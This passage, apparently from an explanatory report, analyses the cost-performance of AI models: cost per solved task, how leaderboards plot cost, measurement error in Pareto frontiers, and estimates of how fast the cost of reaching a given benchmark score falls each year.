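### Cost per solved task

The frontier leaves the buyer to weigh a higher score against a lower price. If failed attempts can be repeated, the two can be combined into one number. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost of a correct solution as

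cost per solved task = cost of one attempt / success rate

A system that succeeds with probability R needs 1/R attempts on average to succeed once. System A succeeds 40% of the time, so it needs an average of 2.5 attempts at $0.05 each, or about $0.13 per solved task. If a system never succeeds, its cost per solved task is infinite.

The formula assumes that somebody notices each failure. If checking an answer costs money, that cost has to be added to the cost of each attempt before dividing by the success rate.

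| System | Free checking | Each check costs $1 | Each check costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($0.05, 40%) | $0.13 | $2.63 | $12.63 |
| B ($0.20, 55%) | $0.36 | $2.18 | $9.45 |
| D ($1, 70%) | $1.43 | $2.86 | $8.57 |
| E ($8, 74%) | $10.81 | $12.16 | $17.57 |

System A is cheapest if checking is free, B if checking costs $1, and D if checking costs $5. Cheap, unreliable systems therefore suit work that a computer can check, such as code with good tests. When an expert has to read every answer, the expert's time can cost more than the model, so a more reliable system can be cheaper overall.

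The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so a model that failed a task once has the same chance of solving it the next time. This is often false. METR found that GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks in one range of lengths, and retrying would not have solved them. If system A always solves the same 40% of tasks and always fails the rest, the formula still gives a cost of $0.13 per solved task, but a buyer who retries the other 60% will spend more money without solving any of them.

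Erol and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating the cost separately for each question. Suppose a model costs $0.05 per attempt and has a 90% chance of answering one question correctly and a 10% chance on another. The expected costs of a correct answer are $0.056 and $0.50, which average $0.28. Using the average success rate of 50% would give $0.10, a little over a third of that.

They also include a human expert as an alternative to the models. For each question, the frontier cost is the lower of the cheapest available model's cost and the estimated cost of hiring the expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right. This keeps the cost finite when every model fails. It also means that a model with a higher price per token can save money if it replaces enough expert work. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small model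 Llama-3.1-8B. But on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with Llama and the expert available, and $2.85 with o1 and the expert.

A buyer who can tell when a model has failed can also spend less than with a random mixture by trying B first and passing only its failures to D. This costs an average of $0.20 plus 45% of $1, or $0.65 per task. Even if B solves no tasks that D can't, the pair still solves 70%, the same as D alone at $1 per task.

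### How three leaderboards plot cost

The three leaderboards draw similar charts, but their axes measure different things.

| Leaderboard | Performance axis | Cost axis | What the chart marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Score on one version of ARC-AGI | Dollars per task, at retail prices | A line through each model's reasoning levels |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Accuracy on one benchmark | Dollars, and separately tokens | The Pareto frontier |
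| Artificial Analysis | An index built from nine evaluations | Weighted average dollars per task | A "Pareto line" and a "most attractive quadrant" |

ARC Prize's chart can leave out the most expensive systems. According to its notes, the leaderboard includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and ARC Prize's testing policy sets the same limit for a single run. Each of Astra's twelve published runs cost more than $17,000. Anyone who builds a frontier from a leaderboard with a spending cap should check results published elsewhere before concluding that no system scores higher.

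Artificial Analysis's chart depends on how it averages cost across evaluations. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it divided the total cost of running the index by the total number of tasks. By August, it was averaging cost within each evaluation and weighting each average by the evaluation's share of the index.

The average cost per task can depend heavily on how it is calculated. In the November version of the index, Artificial Analysis gives 15% of the weight to AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 short questions, and 15% to AA-Briefcase, which has 91 long office tasks. Suppose a question costs a model $0.01 and an office task costs $5. Dividing the total cost by the number of tasks gives $0.16 per task, because the short questions outnumber the long tasks. Weighting the two evaluations equally, as the index does when it calculates the score, gives $2.51. Costs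 calculated by the two methods can't be plotted on the same axis.

Some components of the index are success rates, but the AA-Briefcase component is an Elo rating that Artificial Analysis rescales by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. An index score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that a model solves half of the tasks, and dividing a cost by the index doesn't give a cost per solved task.

### Expensive systems that add little

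All three groups report cases in which a much higher price brought little or no improvement in performance. The procedure places nine of ARC Prize's 14 systems from June 2025 on the frontier. One of the five dominated systems is o3-pro, which scored 59.3% at $4.16 per task, while o3 scored 60.8% at $0.50. Another is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost 15 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored 0.3 points lower.

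Other expensive systems stay on the frontier with small gains in success rate. The cost of each additional solved task is the extra cost per task divided by the increase in success rate. Moving from system D to system E costs another $7 per task and solves another 4% of tasks, so each additional solved task costs $175. Moving from B to D costs $5.33 per additional solved task. If a solution is worth $20 to the buyer and retries are impossible, D is the best choice.

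The same calculation works on real systems. In 2025, Grok 4 scored about 68% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $1 per task, while the newer GPT-5 scored 65.7% at $0.51, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Each additional task Grok 4 solved cost about $21. The o3 preview scored 14.9 points more than the released o3 at 400 times the cost, or about $1,340 per additional solved task. In a record series, the preview's gain would count as by far the larger advance.

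On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis for scientific research, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 30%, while the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. In a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, George Cameron of Artificial Analysis said that slightly older or cheaper models can save a great deal of money. Running the firm's full set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.8 cost over $4,000.

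Erol and colleagues tested whether using more computing power with the same model pays for itself, either through majority voting or through self-refinement, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. Neither technique reduced the frontier cost by much on most kinds of task. The opening example shows why, since three runs and a vote raise the 70% model's score to 78% but also raise its cost per solved task from $1.43 to $3.83.

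### When measurement error changes the frontier

A small error in measuring performance or cost can move a system on or off the frontier. Suppose systems B and C each attempt 100 tasks, and their true success rates are 55% and 52%. The standard error of each score is about 5 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 if the errors are independent. C will then score higher than B in about one test out of three and wrongly appear on the frontier. E will score below D in about one test out of four and wrongly drop off. Each system would have to attempt about 2,200 tasks for the standard error of the difference to fall to half the three-point gap between B and C.

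Errors in cost can change which systems are on the frontier when two systems cost about the same. In the June 2025 table, Claude Sonnet 4 is on the frontier with 40% at $0.366 per task, and o4-mini scores 58.7% at $0.406. If Sonnet's cost were 12% higher, o4-mini would dominate it.

These errors tend to make the measured frontier look better than the true one, because luck helps a system reach the frontier, as it helps a system set a record.

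Leaderboards differ in how many times they repeat each evaluation. ARC Prize publishes a single run per setting, so Astra's 1.3-point advantage at high effort on the provider adapter could be noise. In that case, its adapter frontier would also shrink to one point. Artificial Analysis repeats some evaluations three or five times and runs others once. *AI Agents That Matter* reports the average of five runs for each agent on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with 95% intervals for both accuracy and cost.

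An analyst with results for individual tasks can use a bootstrap to measure how secure each place on the frontier is.

1. Redraw the benchmark's tasks at random, and use the same redrawn set for every system.
2. Recalculate each system's score and average cost on that set, then find the frontier again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each system appears.

A system's place on the frontier is secure if it appears in 95% of the redrawn frontiers. If it appears in only half of them, the benchmark can't separate it from its neighbours, and the chart should show them as tied.

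## Measuring how the cost frontier moves

A frontier chart describes a single date, so to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper, an analyst compares the frontiers on two dates, using the same benchmark, harness and definition of cost for both. Older systems that are still on sale stay on the later chart, so the frontier moves backwards only if a company raises a price or withdraws a model.

### Reading the movement by score or by budget

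Suppose the frontier in year 1 consists of the invented systems A, B, D and E, which score 40% at $0.05 per task, 55% at $0.20, 70% at $1 and 74% at $8. Four new systems come out during the next year and form the frontier in year 2. They score 55% at $0.02, 70% at $0.10, 78% at $1 and 88% at $20.

One way to compare the dates is to fix a score and find the lowest cost of reaching it.

| Score to reach | Lowest cost, year 1 | Lowest cost, year 2 | Fall in cost |
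|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.05 | $0.02 | 2.5 times |
| 55% | $0.20 | $0.02 | 10 times |
| 70% | $1 | $0.10 | 10 times |
| 74% | $8 | $1 | 8 times |
| 88% | not available | $20 | |

The other way is to fix a budget and find the best score it buys.

| Budget per task | Best score, year 1 | Best score, year 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| $0.20 | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
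| $1 | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| $8 | 74% | 78% | 4 points |
| $20 | 74% | 88% | 14 points |

Buyers waiting for a good enough system to become affordable can track the cost of reaching a fixed score, while buyers with a set budget can track the best score it will buy. The record rose by 14 points, but the best score available for $1 per task rose by only 8.

Fixing the score also avoids most of the problems with score scales. Dollars have a true zero, so a tenfold fall in cost is tenfold however it is plotted, while a gain of 8 points at a fixed budget can look large or small depending on the scale. But the method can't measure the fall in cost for a score that no system had reached in year 1. It can also understate the fall at low scores, because the cheapest system in year 2 scores 55% and a buyer who needs only 40% has to pay for the higher score.

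### One number for the whole frontier

The area under the frontier summarizes the scores across a range of budgets in a single number. On a stepped frontier, the analyst multiplies each score by the width of its step, adds the results and divides by the total width to get the average score. This average depends on which range the analyst chooses and on whether the cost axis is logarithmic.

| Range of budgets | Cost axis | Year 1 | Year 2 | Gain in points |
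|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 to $20 | logarithmic | 59.6 | 72.3 | 13 |
| $0.05 to $1 | logarithmic | 48.1 | 66.5 | 18 |
| $1 to $20 | logarithmic | 71.2 | 78.0 | 7 |
| $0.05 to $20 | dollars | 71.6 | 77.6 | 6 |
| $0.05 to $100 | dollars | 73.5 | 85.9 | 12 |

The measured gain between the same two frontiers varies from 6 to 18 points with the choice of axis and budget range. On a dollar axis, budgets between $8 and $20 make up 60% of the range up to $20, so the large improvements below $1 hardly affect the result. Extending that range to $100 doubles the gain, because the new 88% system then sets the frontier over most of the axis. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase in budget the same weight, which is a sensible default when users spend very different amounts.

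The range should start at or above the cost of the cheapest system on the earlier date. Below that cost no system was available, so the analyst would have to invent a score, usually zero. Areas are comparable only if they use the same range and axis, so the analyst should choose both before looking at the results and publish them with the figure.

### Turning a fall in price into a yearly rate

Studies of falling prices cover periods of different lengths, so they usually report a yearly factor:

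yearly factor = (p0/p1)^(365/days)

Here p0 is the starting price and p1 the price a given number of days later. The best-known example comes from Stanford's AI Index 2025, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A million tokens from a model at GPT-3.5's level cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024.

Epoch AI lists the same two prices with exact dates, November 30, 2022 and October 3, 2024, which are 673 days apart. The price fell by a factor of 286 over that period, or a factor of about 21 per year (286^(365/673)). Using only the months gives a gap of 23 months and a factor of 19 per year.

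The starting point affects the measured rate much more than rounding the period by a few weeks. Epoch's threshold for this level is GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU. By March 6, 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed it at $2, a tenfold price drop in 96 days. Measured from that date, the price fell only 8-fold a year. Epoch therefore fits a line to the logarithms of all seven record-low prices. The fitted price falls from about $10 to $0.06, or 16-fold a year. The fitted rate can also be higher than the rate between the first and last prices. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the fitted rate is 40-fold a year, compared with 26-fold between the first and last prices.

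### The cost of ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's o3 preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and ARC Prize's June 2025 table puts its cost at $200 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released 426 days after OpenAI announced o3, scored 98% at $0.52 per task. The cost of scoring at least 75.7% fell by a factor of 385 over that period, equivalent to a factor of about 164 per year. The cost fell faster than this if another model passed 75.7% earlier or more cheaply.

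For the preview's higher score, 87.5%, the estimated rate of decline depends heavily on the starting cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts that run at about $3,000 per task, citing ARC Prize's original announcement, but ARC Prize later estimated that it may have cost $30,000 per task. The first figure implies that the cost fell by a factor of about 1,700 a year, and the second implies a factor of about 12,000.

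These rates don't measure a fall in market price, because OpenAI never sold the preview and its cost is only an estimate. The o3 that OpenAI released was a much cheaper system. Measuring from an experimental run with almost no spending limit makes any later product look like a huge saving.

Tracking the best score at a fixed budget gives a more believable history. At about half a dollar per task, the best score in the June 2025 table was 60.8%, from the released o3. GPT-5 scored 65.7% at $0.51 that August, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% in February 2026. The best score at this budget therefore rose 37 points, or 3.5 log-odds units, in eight months. The record regardless of cost rose from 87.5% to 98%, or 1.9 log-odds units, over the longer period since December 2024. The record series understates progress on this benchmark because the early record was so expensive.

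### Estimates of how fast prices fall

In 2024 the venture capital firm a16z estimated that the price of a token at a constant MMLU score fell about tenfold a year. Later estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold.

Using data on six benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2025, Epoch AI found that the token price of matching a given model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. Miessler, in *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*, quotes Epoch's typical figure as a 50-fold fall a year, or 200-fold after January 2024. Epoch cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

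Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. They combined archived token prices with Epoch's records of how many tokens each model used, and kept only the cost-efficient models, meaning those on the Pareto frontier when they came out. They then fitted

log(cost of the run) = b0 + b1 × log-odds of the score + b2 × time

The coefficient b2 is the change in cost at a constant score. It implies that cost fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 per year on a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified the estimated factor is 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

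Luke Emberson and David Roodman published Epoch's newer estimate in September 2026. They identified the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks, counting both the number of tokens it used and their price. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a method that statisticians apply to computers, the hedonic price index. It is based on a regression:

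log(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect

The capability score comes from an item response model fitted to 64 benchmarks. The month effects measure how prices changed at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026 they fell by 0.51 natural log units a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which means the price fell by a factor of 1.7, or about 40%, each year.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
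|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | Cheapest tokens from a model that reaches a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run, cost-efficient models only | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 times |
| Epoch AI, cost per question | Cheapest way to reach a given score, including token use | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Zhu | List price per token across the market, at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

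### Why the estimates disagree

Token prices and task costs can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that, to score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used some 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. The total cost fell by a factor of three, but the number of tokens fell by a factor of more than eight, so the price per token almost tripled and a token-price index would have recorded a rise. For early reasoning models, such an index errs in the other direction, because they used many more tokens than the cheap models before them. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their estimates are lower than Epoch's first ones.

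How fast costs fall also depends on how recently a score level was first reached. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new record level falls by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut the cost by factors of 75 and 4.7. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports one of the fast cases, in which OpenAI's o3 reached 81.25% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 per question and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for $0.0004. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across GPQA score ranges, with costs falling by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range and 1.7 for the lowest. An average over many levels therefore depends on how many of them are new.

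Studies also differ in which models they include. When Gundlach and colleagues used every model instead of only the cost-efficient ones, the yearly fall shrank from a factor of 5.3 to 3.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7 to 7.0 on the AIME questions. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that a careful buyer would never choose. But even Zhu's series for the lowest price among models above the median capability fell by only 0.46 a year in logarithms, so the choice of models can't fully explain why the estimates differ.

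Zhu's estimate is especially sensitive to the period it covers. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in Zhu's price data, the month after their release. Starting the index one month later lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. The index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

The first version of the paper, published in August 2026, gave a rate of 0.73 because it included August prices, which came from a different source. Most of the movement came from the change of source. Among the 203 models priced in both July and August, the median price change was zero.

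That version also reported a result for the price per completed task, which Zhu withdrew in the November revision. The paper now has three per-task series, which use different methods. One rises by 0.31 a year from April 2025, another rises by 0.79 from September 2025, and the third falls by 0.48 from March 2026. All three intervals include zero. The main weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold estimate.

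Zhu's most worrying finding is that the measured fall in price can depend heavily on which benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Six of these benchmarks showed signs of possible contamination. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but in the version that treats capability scores as exact, it cut the yearly fall in price from 0.89 to 0.38. A price index depends on the distances between models' scores, which can change even when the ranking stays the same.

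All of these studies measure prices, which include profit margins. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Shortages can also raise prices, and Epoch AI expects that scarce computing power could soon make the best models more expensive to access. To get closer to the underlying cost, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which should carry smaller margins because many companies can host them. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the AIME questions. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, they fell about threefold a year, which the researchers attribute to better methods.

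The best-supported estimate is that costs fall by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. A buyer who stays with one model saves little, since list prices for models already on sale fell by about 7% a year in Zhu's data.

### Whether recent records were bought with more inference

Record scores can become more expensive even while every existing score gets cheaper to reach. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, if the price of inference (running a trained model) falls tenfold but a one-point gain in score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

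The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this is a lasting burden on AI progress. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, reinforcement learning mainly helps models by letting them make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for those outputs to benefit. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each new task requires more inference.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He bases this on two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published for o1. With 100 times as much inference, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much. Ord found broadly similar results when he compared o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5.

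Epoch agrees that using more inference is often more efficient than training more, at least on tasks the model can already solve. Its main objection is that the high cost of inference doesn't last. Ord's analysis of the cost of METR's tasks included only models that were the best available at release, so it couldn't show how much the cost of the same performance fell afterwards. Costs fall because hardware improves and because companies train small models to imitate large ones and shorten the reasoning, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

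Epoch also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. In one study at a much smaller scale, a better training algorithm more than doubled the gain from extra reinforcement learning. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

Epoch's reply is convincing about how long the high costs last, but it leaves open how much of each new record comes from extra spending. Epoch also acknowledges that costs may start to fall more slowly, since very small models may never have strong general abilities. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be less reliable elsewhere, so the measured fall in costs may be faster than the real one.

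Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates costs that rise because models do larger tasks, which would also take a person longer, from costs that rise because models use more compute on tasks of the same size. Redwood argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending of the second kind. GPQA Diamond has a fixed set of questions, so a higher cost per question is extra spending on the same work. On METR's time horizons, the longest solved tasks keep growing, so the cost of those tasks would rise even if the price of doing an hour's worth of human work stayed constant.

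### How a record can accelerate when a fixed budget does not

Suppose a model's score in log-odds rises by a each year at constant cost, and by b whenever the natural logarithm of the cost rises by one. If the cost of the record-holding system grows by a factor of G each year, then

speed of the record = a + b × ln(G)

The speed at a fixed budget is always *a*. The record speeds up when companies begin to spend more on each attempt, even if *a* stays constant.

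Among the cost-efficient models in Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA Diamond data, a is 0.68 log-odds units a year and b is 0.57. The table applies these values to an invented benchmark on which companies spend $1 per task until year 2, then triple that amount every year.

| Year | Best score for $1 | Gain in log-odds | Cost of the record | Record | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | | $1 | 27% | |
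| 1 | 42% | 0.68 | $1 | 42% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.68 | $1 | 59% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.68 | $3 | 84% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.68 | $9 | 95% | 1.31 |

The record's slope ratio is 1.9, even though progress for a buyer with $1 was steady. If spending grew 18-fold a year, the ratio would be 3.4. The extra speed lasts only while spending keeps growing. Tripling spending every year for ten years would raise the cost of an attempt from $1 to $59,049, and once that growth stopped, the record's pace would fall back to 0.68 units a year.

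Gundlach and colleagues come closest to measuring both speeds on real benchmarks. They compared the trend in records with the trend among cost-efficient models after adjusting for cost.

| Benchmark | Speed of the record (log-odds a year) | Speed at constant cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.0 | 0.68 | 48% faster |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.0 | 0.89 | 12% faster |
| AIME questions | 2.5 | 2.2 | 14% faster |

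On GPQA Diamond, higher spending seems to account for about a third of the rate at which the record score rose. It accounts for little on the other two benchmarks, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved the skills they test without making each attempt much more expensive. The researchers also plotted the best score under several spending caps. These scores levelled off on GPQA Diamond but rose at similar rates under every cap on the other two. On the AIME questions, a $0.10 budget achieved about the same score as a $1 budget had three months earlier.

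These comparisons are fragile. The record trends use only seven models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the others, and the two columns come from different sets of models. When the researchers adjusted the GPQA records themselves for cost, the speed stayed at 1.0. The same adjustment raised the AIME speed from 2.5 to 3.3, which would mean that higher spending had lowered the scores. Five models are too few to separate the effects of time and cost when both rise together.

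To test for acceleration at a fixed budget, an analyst can build two record series from the same benchmark, one from all systems and one from systems that cost less than a cap such as $1 per task, and fit a breakpoint to each. If only the uncapped series accelerates, increased spending is the likely explanation. If both accelerate, the methods or the hardware improved faster. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a single straight line to each group of models, so their results can't show whether the rate of progress changed. Their price data also start in April 2024, the month to which Epoch dated the speed-up of its index, so there is no earlier period for comparison.
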